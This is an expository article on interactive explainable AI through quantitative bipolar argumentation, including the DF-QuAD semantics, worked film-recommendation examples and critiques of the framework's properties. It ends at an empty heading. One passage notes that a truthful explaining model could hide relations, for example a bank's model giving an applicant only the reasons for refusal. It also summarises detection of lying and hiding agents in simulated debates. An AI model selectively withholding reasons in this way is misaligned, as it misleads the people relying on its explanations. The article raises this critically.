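# Interactive explanations as conflict resolution: how an AI model and a human exchange arguments about a prediction

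## Arguments, their strength, and why explanations became dialogues

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) develops ways to tell people why an AI model produced a particular output. In most XAI methods, the model makes a prediction, a second procedure works out which parts of the input mattered, and a person reads the result but cannot reply. A smaller line of work treats explanation as an exchange in which the person and the machine may disagree and can answer each other with reasons. *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (Rago, Li and Toni, 2023) gives this idea a general formal framework. The framework is built on computational argumentation, a branch of logic that represents reasons as points in a graph and works out how strong each one is after accounting for the effects of the others.

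### A recommendation and a list of features

Suppose a streaming service recommends a film and shows the user three features behind the recommendation. The user rated the director's earlier films highly (a plus), reviewers praise the cast (a plus), and the film runs for three hours (a minus). Popular methods such as SHAP and LIME explain predictions in roughly this way, by giving each input feature a score for how far it pushed the prediction up or down.

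The user may well disagree. Perhaps she plans to watch the film over two evenings, so its length hardly matters to her. Perhaps she accepts all three features but still thinks the recommendation is wrong because she no longer likes this director. The list gives her no way to raise either objection. Rago and colleagues call such explanations static, and they include counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have altered the output.

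In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers, all of whom already used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Of the 26, 25 disliked being unable to hold a conversation with an explanation, 24 disliked being unable to follow up on it, and 24 disliked not knowing how accurate it was. Many pictured the model as a colleague whom they could ask to account for a decision. The interviews are good evidence of frustration but weaker evidence that dialogue would help, since the interviewees were describing a tool they wished for.

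### Explanation as a social act

The theoretical case for dialogue comes largely from *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Miller draws four findings from that research. People ask why one thing happened instead of another. They expect one or two selected causes, not the full set. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. Finally, explanation is social, because one person transfers knowledge to another through interaction and adapts it to what they think the other person believes.

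One experiment in the survey illustrates this last point. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight, and asked them to explain to a partner why he did it. Some participants believed their partner knew about George's character, while others believed their partner knew about the circumstances of the fight. Participants adjusted their explanations to include what they thought their partner didn't know. A fixed list of features cannot adapt to its reader in this way.

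Miller also reports a finding by the psychologists Charles Antaki and Ivan Leudar that most statements people make while explaining are meant to support a claim. "The water is hot because the central heating is on" gives the cause to a listener who knows that the water is hot, but to one who doubts it, the same sentence is an argument that the water must be hot. So explaining turns into arguing as soon as the listener is unconvinced. Miller asks what an explaining machine should do when a person does not accept its explanation, but he leaves the question open. In his imaginary conversation with a program that has labelled a picture as a spider, the person asks why it is not a beetle, how the program counted the legs, and why it is not an octopus. The program answers each question sensibly, but nothing the person says could change the label.

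Miller's evidence is about people explaining things to people, and he relies on the claim that people will expect the same of machines. Interactive explanation was not new when he wrote, either. He describes systems from the early 1990s, among them Alison Cawsey's EDGE, which planned an explanation step by step and kept a record of what the user seemed to know. He suspects that later researchers dropped the idea because neural networks are harder to discuss than the explicit rules that the early systems explained.

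Conversation has since returned in systems such as TalkToModel, which turns a user's question into an analysis of the model and reports the result. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites such systems in describing a shift from one-shot to interactive explanation. The measured benefits are mixed so far. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues asked 42 people to predict bicycle rentals with the help of a deliberately flawed model. Everyone saw the same charts of the model's reasoning, but one group could also question a chatbot, while the other had a fixed page of questions and answers. Participants had an average error of about 99 rentals, against the model's 121, but the two groups did equally well. The paper presents this as a preliminary test of its design, and participants made only modest use of the help available. In a much smaller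 study, *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026), five participants tried both a chat assistant and a conventional dashboard and saw the two as complements. When asked to describe the underlying model, one of the five instead described the language model that ran the chat.

A system of this type can answer a user who asks why the film's length matters, but it also needs a way to handle objections. If she replies that length does not matter in her case, argumentation lets the system treat her reply as a reason, relate it to the reasons already given, and work out whether the recommendation still stands.

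### Arguments in a graph

In this field an argument is any statement that can count for or against another. The theory does not look inside it, so an argument may be a sentence, a film's feature or a group of neurons. Two relations connect arguments. One argument attacks another if it counts against it, and supports another if it counts in its favour. The claim in dispute is the explanandum, written e. The film recommendation then becomes four arguments:

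- e: you would enjoy this film.
- d: you rated the director's earlier films highly. (Supports e.)
- c: reviewers praise the cast. (Supports e.)
- l: the film runs for three hours. (Attacks e.)

A graph of this kind is a bipolar argumentation framework, or BAF. It consists of a finite set of arguments, a set of attacks and a set of supports. Each attack or support is an ordered pair of arguments, and no pair can be both. Rago and colleagues add three restrictions. The explanandum does not attack or support any argument, every other argument has a path to it, and no path leads from an argument back to itself. These restrictions keep the discussion on the subject and rule out circular reasoning.

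The earliest frameworks had only attacks, so a person could defend a claim only by attacking whatever attacked it. *A Little of That Human Touch* (Rago, 2024) cites user studies which found that people treat this kind of defence as distinct from support. In the film example, "Reviewers praise the cast" is a reason to watch the film, whereas "You will watch it over two evenings" only weakens the complaint about its length.

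A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF, extends a BAF by giving every argument a base score, which is its strength before the other arguments are considered. The base score might come from reviewers' votes in a film service, or from a person's own opinion. A rule called a gradual semantics then computes each argument's strength after accounting for its attackers and supporters. When strengths run from 0 to 1, Rago and colleagues treat a strength below 0.5 as a negative stance, exactly 0.5 as neutral and above 0.5 as positive. They acknowledge that this cut is crude, because 0.49 and 0.51 count as opposite stances, but it lets two parties who measure strength in different ways tell whether they disagree.

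### Computing strength with DF-QuAD

All of their worked examples use a gradual semantics called DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate), which handles one argument at a time, in two steps.

The first step combines the attackers into one total and, separately, the supporters into another. A single argument contributes its own strength. Two arguments with strengths v₁ and v₂ combine as

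v₁ + v₂ − v₁·v₂

and a third combines with the total of the first two in the same way, and so on. If there are no arguments on one side, the total for that side is 0. The order makes no difference and the total never exceeds 1. Each further argument closes a fraction of the remaining gap to 1, so a second reason of the same strength adds less than the first.

The second step moves the base score. Write v₀ for the base score, v⁻ for the attackers' total and v⁺ for the supporters' total. Then:

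- if v⁻ is at least as large as v⁺, the strength is v₀ − v₀·(v⁻ − v⁺);
- if v⁺ is larger, the strength is v₀ + (1 − v₀)·(v⁺ − v⁻).

So the base score moves towards 0 if the attackers have the larger total and towards 1 if the supporters do. The difference between the totals is the fraction of the distance to that end that the score moves. If the totals are equal, the score doesn't change.

In the film example, three arguments bear on the recommendation e, which has a base score of 0.5. The director (d) and the cast (c) support it, with base scores of 0.5 each, and the film's length (l) attacks it, with a base score of 0.8. Nothing attacks or supports these three arguments, so their strengths equal their base scores. The supporters' total is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. The attackers' total is 0.8, which is 0.05 higher, so the strength of e is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475. With these scores, the film's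 length outweighs the director and the cast together, and the stance is narrowly negative.

Suppose the user now adds her objection, h, that you will watch it over two evenings. It attacks l and has a base score of 0.5. Strengths feed forward through the graph, so l must be computed first. It has one attacker of strength 0.5 and no supporters, so it falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The supporters of e are now ahead by 0.75 − 0.4 = 0.35, and e rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.675. The stance has become positive because the user disputed the role of one feature, which she could not do with the original list. She did not have to say whether the film was any good.

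### Other rules, other verdicts

DF-QuAD is one of many rules, and three others recur in this literature.

QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD, computes one value from a claim's attackers and another from its supporters, and averages the two only when both are present. This can make a claim's strength change abruptly. A claim with a base score of 0.5 and one supporter of strength 0.5 has a strength of 0.75, but adding an attacker of almost no strength triggers the averaging and lowers it to about 0.625. *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (Rago, Toni and colleagues, 2016) introduced DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free QuAD, to remove this discontinuity.

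The restricted Euler-based semantics (REB) adds the supporters' strengths, subtracts the attackers', and puts the result into an exponential formula that keeps each argument's strength from falling below the square of its base score. The quadratic energy semantics (QEM) squares the same difference, so a small difference leaves an argument's strength close to its base score, while a large one moves it most of the way to 0 or 1.

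These differences can decide the outcome. In the film example, before the user's objection, DF-QuAD gave e a score of 0.475. Under QEM, the supporters add up to 1.0 against the attacker's 0.8, and e scores about 0.519; under REB, it scores about 0.534. Two parties with the same arguments and base scores would therefore hold opposite stances on the film if one used DF-QuAD and the other used QEM or REB. This case is close to the dividing line, though, and the rules often differ only in degree. In *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) work through a debate about AI and jobs in which one strong attacker faces two weak supporters. DF-QuAD gives 0.19, QEM 0.37 and REB 0.41, all negative.

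The two parties to the film dispute can disagree without either being mistaken. DF-QuAD discounts the second supporter, while the other two rules count it in full. The discount suits someone who suspects that praise for the director and praise for the cast overlap, but not someone who sees them as separate merits. Aurisicchio, Baroni and colleagues (2015) argued that the search for a universally best method of decision support is ill-posed, and that methods should be compared in context, with attention to how the people involved think.

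For each rule they examine, Alfano and colleagues find a simple case where the result is implausible. In DF-QuAD, a single unopposed attacker of strength 1 reduces a claim to 0, whatever its base score. Adding another such attacker and one supporter of strength 1 restores the claim to its full base score, even though there are twice as many attackers as supporters. In REB, attacks have no effect on a claim with a base score of 1. In QEM, only the difference between the two sides matters, so if all arguments have strength 1, two attackers against no supporters have the same effect as 1,002 against 1,000.

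Formal principles do not settle the choice of semantics either. The same paper checks the rules against twelve principles from earlier research, such as the requirement that attack and support carry equal weight. DF-QuAD fails five of them. QEM satisfies all twelve, but the paper still rejects its result for the lopsided crowd. It proposes two new semantics that also satisfy all twelve. Each comes in two versions, and one also has a setting for how much the other arguments weigh against the base score, so the user still has to choose. Rago and colleagues avoid choosing a single semantics. In their argumentative exchange, each side keeps its own semantics private, and the two compare only their stances.

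## How a machine and a human exchange arguments

An argumentative exchange (AX) is a sequence of steps in which agents add attacks and supports to a shared graph about one explanandum, e. The agents start with different stances on e, and the exchange ends when their stances match or when they give up. Rago and colleagues define AXs for two or more agents, who may have equal or unequal roles. In explanation, the agents are usually a machine that has made a prediction and a person who disputes it.

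### What each agent brings

Each agent has what the paper calls a private triple:

- The evaluation range is the scale on which the agent scores arguments. It has positive, neutral and negative parts, with every positive value above every neutral one and every neutral value above every negative one.
- The private graph is a QBAF about e, built from the arguments the agent knows, with base scores on the agent's own scale.
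- The semantics is the rule, such as DF-QuAD, that the agent uses to compute strengths.

The two scales don't have to match. A machine could score arguments from 0 to 1 while a person uses one to five stars, with three as neutral. Each agent can still report whether its view of e is positive, neutral or negative.

The framework takes both private graphs as given. The machine's graph might come from the model it is explaining, and the person's might come from her own knowledge and opinions.

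### How the shared graph grows

The shared graph is called the exchange graph. At step 0 it contains only e. Each later step then goes as follows:

1. One or more agents contribute attacks or supports from their private graphs, or stay silent.
2. The exchange graph takes in these relations and any new arguments that come with them. Nothing ever leaves it.
3. A record, the contributor mapping, stores who contributed each relation and at which step. Every relation has exactly one contributor, so nobody repeats a point.
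4. Every other agent learns whatever is new to it. It copies the new relations and arguments into its private graph and chooses a base score for each learnt argument.
5. Each agent works out its strength for e in private and shares only its stance.

Agents contribute relations between arguments, so someone who brings up a film's reviews must also say which argument the reviews count for or against.

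An agent must learn the arguments that others contribute, but it chooses their base scores, which can reflect how far it trusts the contributor or how good it finds the argument. Under DF-QuAD, an argument with a base score of 0 and no supporters has no effect on any other argument, so an agent can learn an objection without changing its position. Scales, semantics and the base scores of known arguments stay fixed during the exchange, so an agent's view of an argument can change later only if new arguments affect it.

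The agents therefore share their stances on e and the relations they choose to contribute. They keep the rest of their graphs private, along with their base scores, strengths and semantics. The machine can detect that the person disagrees, but it can't determine whether her score for e is 0.51 or 0.99, or which of her arguments is responsible for that score.

The agents start with different stances on e. The exchange is resolved if they first reach the same stance at its last step, and unresolved if their stances differ at every step. A turn-making function determines which agents may contribute and when. An exchange can end unresolved because every agent passes on its turn.

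### A disagreement in numbers

Rago and colleagues illustrate the definition with an example whose arguments are only letters. To give the letters some content, suppose that a machine predicts that a user won't enjoy a certain film, and she thinks she will. The arguments might be:

- e: you would enjoy this film.
- a: the plot is slow. (Attacks e.)
- b: the acting is good. (Supports e.)
- c: many reviewers complain about the pacing. (Supports a.)
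- d: a friend of yours found the film gripping. (Attacks a.)
- f: the lead actor won an award for the role. (Supports b.)

Both sides know a and b. Only the machine knows c, and only the user knows d and f. Both use DF-QuAD on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. They start with these values:

| Argument | Machine's base score | Machine's strength | User's base score | User's strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
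| e | 0.7 | 0.336 | 0.6 | 0.712 |
| a | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| c | 0.6 | 0.6 | unknown to her | unknown to her |
| d | unknown to it | unknown to it | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| f | unknown to it | unknown to it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For the machine, the reviewers' complaints raise a to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. The attack on e then exceeds the support from b by 0.52, so e falls to 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.52 = 0.336 and the machine's stance is negative. For the user, her friend's opinion lowers a to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32, and the award raises b to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The support then exceeds the attack by 0.28, so e rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.712 and the user's stance is positive.

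The machine and the user disagree because they have different information. Without c, d and f, e would be 0.42 for the machine and 0.24 for the user, and both would predict that she would dislike the film. Her optimism depends entirely on the friend and the award, which the machine has no information about.

At step 1, the machine contributes the attack from a on e, and the user contributes the support from b. Each gives a reason for its stance, but the other already had that reason in its private graph, so no score changes.

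At step 2, the machine contributes the support from c for a. This is new to the user, who has to add it to her graph and choose a base score for it. Suppose she doesn't think much of film reviewers and gives c only 0.2. Her a now has an attacker of strength 0.6 and a supporter of strength 0.2, so it comes to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48. The support for e is still ahead, by 0.12, and e comes to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.648. The machine's argument has cost the film some of its appeal, but her stance is still positive and the conflict remains. (The paper prints 0.32 as the strength of a at this point. That was its value before she learnt c, and the paper's own result of 0.648 for e requires 0.48.)

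If she trusts the reviewers completely and gives c a base score of 1, a rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88. The attack on e now exceeds the support by 0.28, so e falls to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.432. Both stances are negative, so the exchange is resolved.

The tipping point lies between these two cases and depends on her base score for c, which the machine can neither observe nor set. Her score for e reaches 0.5 when the attack exceeds the support by one sixth. This requires a strength of about 0.767 for a, and therefore a base score of about 0.56 for c. The machine's base score for c is 0.6. With that value, her score for e would be 0.48, so she would change sides if her trust in the reviewers matched the machine's base score.

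A resolved exchange stops at the first agreement. This can be too soon, and it means that who persuades whom can depend on who speaks first. In the paper's example, if the user gives in at step 2, she never mentions the award. Another continuation of the example shows that mentioning it could have turned the machine's stance positive.

### Earlier frameworks and the public verdict

Much of this design comes from two earlier models of debate. In *Identifying Malicious Behavior in Multi-party Bipolar Argumentation Debates*, Kontarinis and Toni (2015) gave each user of a debating site a private BAF and let users add attacks and supports to a common graph, one step at a time. Rago and colleagues took the idea of contributing relations from this model. In *Multiagent Dynamics of Gradual Argumentation Semantics*, Dupuis de Tarlé, Bonzon and Maudet (2022) used only attacks, but their public graph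 also starts with just the disputed issue. They also apply a gradual semantics to graphs in which every argument leads to the issue, a restriction the AX borrows.

Both earlier models use the shared graph to compute a public score for the issue. Kontarinis and Toni's users try to raise or lower that score, and the agents of Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues try to bring it close to their own opinion. An AX has no public score, and each agent judges e by everything it knows, including what it hasn't shared.

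In the film example, the exchange graph contains only e, a and b after step 1. The verdict on e from that graph is negative with either side's base scores (0.42 or 0.24), so a public evaluation would favour the machine. But the user still scores e at 0.712 because of two arguments she hasn't mentioned. If the aim is to explain a prediction to her, her own view is the one that matters. The drawback of relying on it is that an outsider who reads the exchange at this point can't see why she is unconvinced.

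*Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (Polberg and Hunter, 2017) provides some evidence that real people are like this. Participants followed dialogues in five stages and said at each stage how far they agreed with the statements, why, and how they thought the statements were related. They used personal knowledge that they did not necessarily disclose, and new, correct information did not necessarily change their beliefs. An AX can represent undisclosed knowledge as arguments that stay in a private graph, and resistance to new information as a low base score for a learnt argument. Polberg and Hunter call their results indicative because the study was exploratory.

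The AX also differs from the model of Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues in that its agents always learn a new argument, while theirs learn it only with some probability. In 1,000 simulated debates among seven agents, final opinions tended to be closer together when agents were more likely to learn (a correlation of −0.67 between learning probability and spread). Compulsory learning should therefore favour agreement, but it can also move agents apart. In one of their examples, two agents both score the issue at 0.5, for different reasons. When one learns a single argument from the other, its score rises to 0.67.

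### What the framework assumes

Rago and colleagues consider only truthful agents, which contribute only relations from their own private graphs and so cannot invent reasons. Kontarinis and Toni count two behaviours as malicious: a lie, where a user contributes a relation she doesn't hold, and a hide, where she passes although she holds one that would change the issue's score. A truthful agent in an AX can still hide any relation it holds. It can even put forward an argument that it privately scores close to 0, because the truthfulness condition applies to relations and not to their strength. This is a low standard for a machine that explains its own prediction, since a bank's model could give an applicant only the reasons for refusing her loan.

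An agent that breaks the rule is also hard to catch, because its private graph is hidden. Kontarinis and Toni tried to identify offenders in 100,000 simulated debates from their behaviour, such as how often they passed and how one-sided their contributions were. About a third of users lied more than average. Of the users flagged for this, 69% were flagged correctly, but the method missed 59% of those who lied more than average. Only 52% of the flags for hiding were correct.

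Contributions are also permanent. People do take things back, though Rago and colleagues describe permanence as in line with human practice. If the user remembers that her friend was talking about a different film, she can't delete d or lower its base score. She can attack d only if that attack was already in her private graph, because private graphs grow only through what other agents contribute. Agents therefore can't think of new arguments during an AX. This guarantees that they eventually run out of arguments to contribute, but it fits badly with explanation, since a person who hears an unexpected reason may well think of a new reply.

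The ban on cycles seems to be a smaller limitation. It allows a rule like DF-QuAD to start with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters and work towards e. *Towards a Benchmark of Natural Language Arguments* (2014) presents bipolar graphs of debates from the websites Debatepedia and ProCon, and none of them contains a cycle. But these are written debates with arguments sorted into pro and con, and live disputes can be less orderly. The user might say that the reviewers are unreliable because they panned a film she loved, and the machine might answer that her taste is unreliable because she loved a film the reviewers panned. Each argument attacks the other, but an AX can include only one of the two attacks.

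A more serious restriction is that when both agents know two arguments, they must agree on whether one attacks the other, supports it or does neither. Rago and colleagues call this a "lingua franca" and leave its effect on exchanges with real people to future work. Suppose the machine treats a film's three-hour length as a reason against it, while the user loves long films. She can attack the argument or, if it is new to her, give it a low base score, but she can't treat the length as a reason in the film's favour. Disagreement about a feature's role is one of the cases Rago and colleagues use to motivate interactive explanation, but their framework captures such disagreement only partly.

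Polberg and Hunter's participants did not always share such a language. They sometimes read a relation differently from how the researchers intended, and sometimes said two statements were connected without being sure how. The relation can't always be inferred from the arguments' wording either. In the Debatepedia data of *Towards a Benchmark of Natural Language Arguments*, 38% of the supporting pairs involved no entailment, and 29% of the attacking pairs involved no contradiction. In *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, Kori, Rago and Toni (2025) later dropped the assumption of a shared language and let agents interpret each other's opinions differently from how they were stated.

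The cut at 0.5 makes outcomes sensitive to tiny differences. If the user gives c a base score of 0.55, her e comes to 0.504 and the conflict continues, but at 0.56 it comes to 0.499 and the conflict ends. Yet a fall from 0.712 to 0.504 leaves the conflict unresolved. The definition would allow a wider neutral band, but that would have the same problem at its edges. Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues avoid the problem with a comfort zone, an interval around an agent's own opinion within which it accepts the public score. This works because their agents and public graph all use the same semantics and scale, which an AX does not require.

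## What a good exchange should satisfy

An exchange can follow all the rules and still be a poor explanation. For instance, an agent might change its mind for no visible reason, or two agents might fail to agree without either seeing the other's objections. Rago and colleagues define five properties that an exchange should have to serve as an explanation. In Proposition 1, they state that every AX has three of these: connectedness, acyclicity and contributor irrelevance. The other two are resolution representation, which applies if the agents agree, and conflict representation, which applies if they don't. Each holds only under further conditions. The proofs are short, and some rely on unstated assumptions.

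### Connectedness and acyclicity

Connectedness requires every argument in the exchange graph to be linked to the rest of the discussion. Suppose a machine predicts that a user won't enjoy a film, and she replies that the cinema has comfortable seats, without saying what this counts for or against. Her reply would violate connectedness and give the machine nothing to answer. Such replies can't occur in an AX because agents contribute only relations that lead to e.

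This guarantees a link but not relevance. The exchange would still be connected if the user offered the seats as support for e and the machine gave them a base score of 0.

Acyclicity means that the exchange graph contains no circular reasoning. A violation would be "the film is good because reliable reviewers praised it, and they are reliable because they praise good films like this one". Each claim supports the other, with no independent evidence for either.

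Cycles in the graph can also prevent argument strengths from ever settling, as *CE-QArg* (Yin, Potyka and Toni, 2024) points out. If two arguments attack each other and both have a base score of 1, DF-QuAD sets the strength of each to 1 minus the strength of the other. Any two strengths that add up to 1 satisfy this, so there is no single answer. A program that starts both at 1 and updates them together will switch them between 0 and 1 forever.

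The definition of an AX keeps cycles out of the exchange graph, but private graphs can still acquire them. Suppose the machine's and the user's private graphs both include two arguments against the film, that few people saw it and that its plot is slow. In the machine's graph, the small audience suggests poor word of mouth, which suggests a slow plot. In the user's graph, the slow plot made cinemas drop the film early, which supports the claim that few people saw it. Neither chain is circular, but if the machine contributes its chain, the user has to learn it, and her private graph then contains a loop from the slow plot to the small audience and back.

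The exchange graph contains only the machine's half of the loop, so the exchange still satisfies acyclicity. But the user's private graph now contains the whole loop, so she can no longer compute the strengths of her arguments one at a time. Requiring private graphs to stay acyclic would forbid the machine's contribution, but the machine has no access to the user's half of the loop and so can't detect that its contribution would break the rule.

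### Contributor irrelevance

Contributor irrelevance applies to any two exchanges in which the agents start with the same private graphs and end with the same exchange graph. It requires each agent to reach the same final stance on e in both, regardless of who contributed each relation and in what order. Without this property, a machine could change the outcome of an explanation by presenting the same reasons in a different order.

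The paper's proof relies on an agent's private graph growing only through the exchange, so the same starting graph and the same exchange graph must produce the same final graph. This is correct for the graphs, but strengths also depend on base scores. The proof leaves these out, and elsewhere the paper lets an agent set them according to its trust in the contributor.

The film example from the previous section shows how the property can fail. The user scored e at 0.648 if she gave the reviewers' complaints (c) a base score of 0.2, and at 0.432 if she gave them 1. Suppose her brother, who also knows about the complaints, joins the exchange. She gives c a base score of 0.2 if she hears it from the machine and 1 if she hears it from him. The starting graphs and the final exchange graph are the same in both cases, but her stance is positive in one and negative in the other.

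With only two agents, the user can learn c only from the machine, so the contributor can't vary, but the order of the arguments still can. Suppose the machine has another argument, k, that an anonymous forum post calls the film dull. Like c, k supports the claim that the plot is slow (a). The user always gives k a base score of 0.2. She gives c a base score of 0.5 if the machine presents it before k, but only 0.2 if the machine has already tried to persuade her with the forum post.

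- If the machine contributes c first, her e falls from 0.712 to 0.528. When k follows, the two supporters of a combine to 0.6, which exactly offsets the friend's favourable opinion (d). Her a returns to 0.8, and her e falls to 0.48. The exchange is resolved.
- If the machine contributes k first, her e falls to 0.648. When c follows, the supporters of a combine to only 0.36. Her a is 0.608, and her e ends at about 0.595. The conflict remains.

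The missing condition is that each agent's base score for an argument depends only on that argument, not on who contributed it, when, or what came before. The final private graphs then have the same base scores as well as the same relations, so they give the same strengths and the proof holds.

But trusting particular speakers is often reasonable, and the condition rules it out. If the user's brother has seen the film, she has good reason to trust him over the machine. The effect of order is harder to defend, since the forum post doesn't make the professional reviews less accurate.

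### Pro and con arguments

The two remaining properties depend on which side an argument is on. Rago and colleagues decide this by counting attacks. An argument is pro if it has a path to e with an even number of attacks, and con if it has a path with an odd number. In the film example, good acting (b) supports e directly, so its path contains no attacks and it is pro. The slow plot (a) attacks e, so it is con. The reviewers' complaints (c) support a, so their path to e also contains one attack and they are con. The friend's view that the film was gripping (d) attacks a, so its path to e contains two attacks and it is pro.

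An argument with several paths can be both pro and con. Yin and colleagues, who build on this definition, classify the influence of such an argument as "unknown". They give an example in which raising an argument's base score from 0 to 1 first increases the strength of the main claim and then decreases it. Under DF-QuAD, if all of an argument's paths are pro, raising its base score can never lower the strength of e, and if all are con, raising it can never increase the strength of e.

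Even then, the label gives only the direction of an argument's possible effect on the claim. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) notes that DF-QuAD satisfies monotonicity but not strict monotonicity, so a better set of reasons never weakens a claim but may leave its strength unchanged. For example, if e already has a supporter of strength 1, the supporters' total is at its maximum, and another supporter adds nothing, although it is still pro. *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (2024) examines a stricter principle, under which an argument makes a positive contribution only if the claim would be weaker without it.

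### Resolution representation

Resolution representation applies to exchanges that end in agreement. The final exchange graph must contain at least one pro argument if an agent's stance on e has become more positive, and at least one con argument if it has become more negative. Otherwise, a reader would see the agent change its mind without finding any argument for the change.

The paper approaches this property through Proposition 2, which applies to agents that use DF-QuAD. If e's strength rises for an agent from one step to the next, the set of pro arguments in the exchange graph has grown, and if it falls, the set of con arguments has grown. The proof relies on monotonicity. New con arguments can't raise e's strength, so a rise must come from new pro arguments.

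However, that something need not be a new argument. Suppose the machine recommends a film and the user doubts she would enjoy it. The machine has already given two arguments supporting e: the acting is good (b), and the director is known for her work with actors (g). The user gives e, b and g base scores of 0.2 each. The supporters' total is 0.36, so her score for e is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.488, which is narrowly negative.

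The machine then contributes a support from g to b, since we can expect better acting from a director who works well with actors. The user's b rises to 0.36, the supporters' total rises to 0.488, and her e rises to about 0.590. She now agrees with the machine, but b and g were already pro, so the set of pro arguments is unchanged and Proposition 2 fails in this case.

The effect doesn't depend on the particular numbers. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025) gives each attack and support a weight and proves that changing these weights moves DF-QuAD's results in the expected direction, so a heavier support never weakens its target. Adding a relation is the same as raising its weight from 0 to 1, and this can change e without any new argument.

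The requirement that agents agree on the relations between arguments they both know might exclude this case. If it applies throughout the exchange, the user must have the support from g to b as soon as she learns g. The machine would then have to contribute both relations from g together, the set of pro arguments would grow in the same step as e, and Proposition 2 would still hold. If the requirement applies only to what the agents know at the start, the counterexample is still valid. A simple fix is to count pro paths instead of pro arguments, because the new support creates a second path from g to e.

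By Proposition 3, every resolved exchange between agents that use DF-QuAD satisfies resolution representation. This requires less than Proposition 2. The exchange graph starts with only e, so the final graph only has to contain at least one argument on the appropriate side. In the example above, b and g meet this requirement even though neither was new at the last step.

Proposition 3 has a different gap. The labels pro and con depend on paths in the exchange graph, while each agent computes strengths in its private graph, which may contain other paths. Suppose the machine doubts that the user would enjoy a film, and she thinks she would. Its private graph contains these arguments:

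- j: the film is full of jokes. (Attacks e, because she usually prefers serious films, and attacks m. Base score 0.2.)
- m: the subject is too grim. (Attacks e. Base score 1.)
- s: you like the director. (Supports e. Base score 0.8.)

The machine gives e a base score of 0.5. The jokes (j) reduce m to 0.8, the two attackers of e combine to 0.84, and the supporter has 0.8, so e is 0.48. The user knows about the jokes but not about m or s. She concedes that the jokes count against the film and adds that the trailer is mostly jokes (t), which supports j. The machine gives t a base score of 0.5, which raises j to 0.6 and so lowers m to 0.4. The attackers of e now combine to 0.76, so e rises to 0.52.

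The two sides agree that she would enjoy the film, but the exchange graph contains only j and t, both con arguments. Resolution representation therefore fails, even though the exchange is resolved and both agents can use DF-QuAD. The machine's verdict changed because the jokes made the grim subject less of a problem, but the machine never mentioned that subject. The effect of j also changes direction. If the machine had given the trailer argument t a base score of 1, j would have risen to 1 and e would have fallen to 0.4.

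This failure can occur only when an agent concedes a point against its own side, because each agent's view changes only through what the other contributes. But a rule against concessions would be a serious drawback in an explanation, since a machine that recommends a film should be able to acknowledge that the film is long.

Rago and colleagues conjecture that Proposition 2 extends to other gradual semantics. *Argumentation for Common Ground* reports that the quadratic energy semantics (QEM) satisfies both monotonicity and its strict version, so the main step of the proof should hold for QEM. The counterexample with the director also holds, since strengthening b would raise e under QEM too.

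Resolution representation is a weak property even when it holds, because the argument it requires need not have changed anyone's mind. In the original film example, the machine first contributed the slow plot (a), which the user already knew about. If the complaints (c) later change her mind, a alone satisfies the property, although it had no effect on her score.

*Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón, 2025) sets a stricter standard. It examines why two claims swap places in order of strength after a QBAF is updated. A change is sufficient if it could have produced the swap alone, and counterfactual if it is sufficient and undoing it, with the other changes left in place, would restore the original order. In the paper's example, a trader who preferred to sell a commodity switches to buying after one argument gains strength and two new ones are added.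 The stronger argument would have been enough on its own to cause the switch, and so would one of the new arguments, which counts against selling. Only the addition of that new argument is also counterfactual, because removing it would reverse the switch.

The same test works for a stance if we compare e with the neutral value of 0.5. When the user gives the complaints a base score of 1, they pass, because they are the only thing she learnt and without them her e would return from 0.432 to 0.712. The slow plot fails because it was in her graph before the exchange. This test would show why she changed her mind, but it requires access to her private graph. A reader can check resolution representation from the exchange graph and the agents' stances.

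### Conflict representation

If the agents still disagree at the end, conflict representation requires the exchange graph to contain at least one pro and one con argument. A user who remains unconvinced should be able to see reasons on both sides.

The film exchange satisfies this when the user gives the complaints only 0.2 and keeps her positive stance. By the definition above, the final graph contains one pro argument, b, and two con arguments, a and c. (The paper's illustration of conflict representation swaps pro and con.) If the user had said only that she disagreed, the graph would have contained only a and c. That would violate the property and leave her with little more than a static explanation.

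Propositions 4 and 6 guarantee conflict representation for two of the behaviours in the next section, provided that each agent contributes at least once. A greedy agent contributes the strongest argument it has for its own side, so the agent with the higher stance adds a pro argument and the other adds a con argument, which proves Proposition 4. A counterfactual agent uses its own base scores on the exchange graph to choose the contribution it expects to move e furthest in its direction. Without a pro argument in that graph, e couldn't rise, so if an agent expects its contribution to raise e, the graph must contain a pro argument afterwards. The same reasoning applies in reverse to an agent that wants to lower e.

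Hidden paths don't invalidate these proofs, because the agents choose their contributions from the same graph used to count pro and con arguments for the property. But the proofs require each agent to contribute, and a designer can't make an unwilling person explain herself.

An exchange can satisfy conflict representation even if the arguments in the graph aren't the reasons the agents still disagree. The good acting (b) satisfies it, although the machine already knew about the acting and the user's positive stance depends on the friend and the award, which she hasn't shared.

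### Truth, faithfulness and understanding

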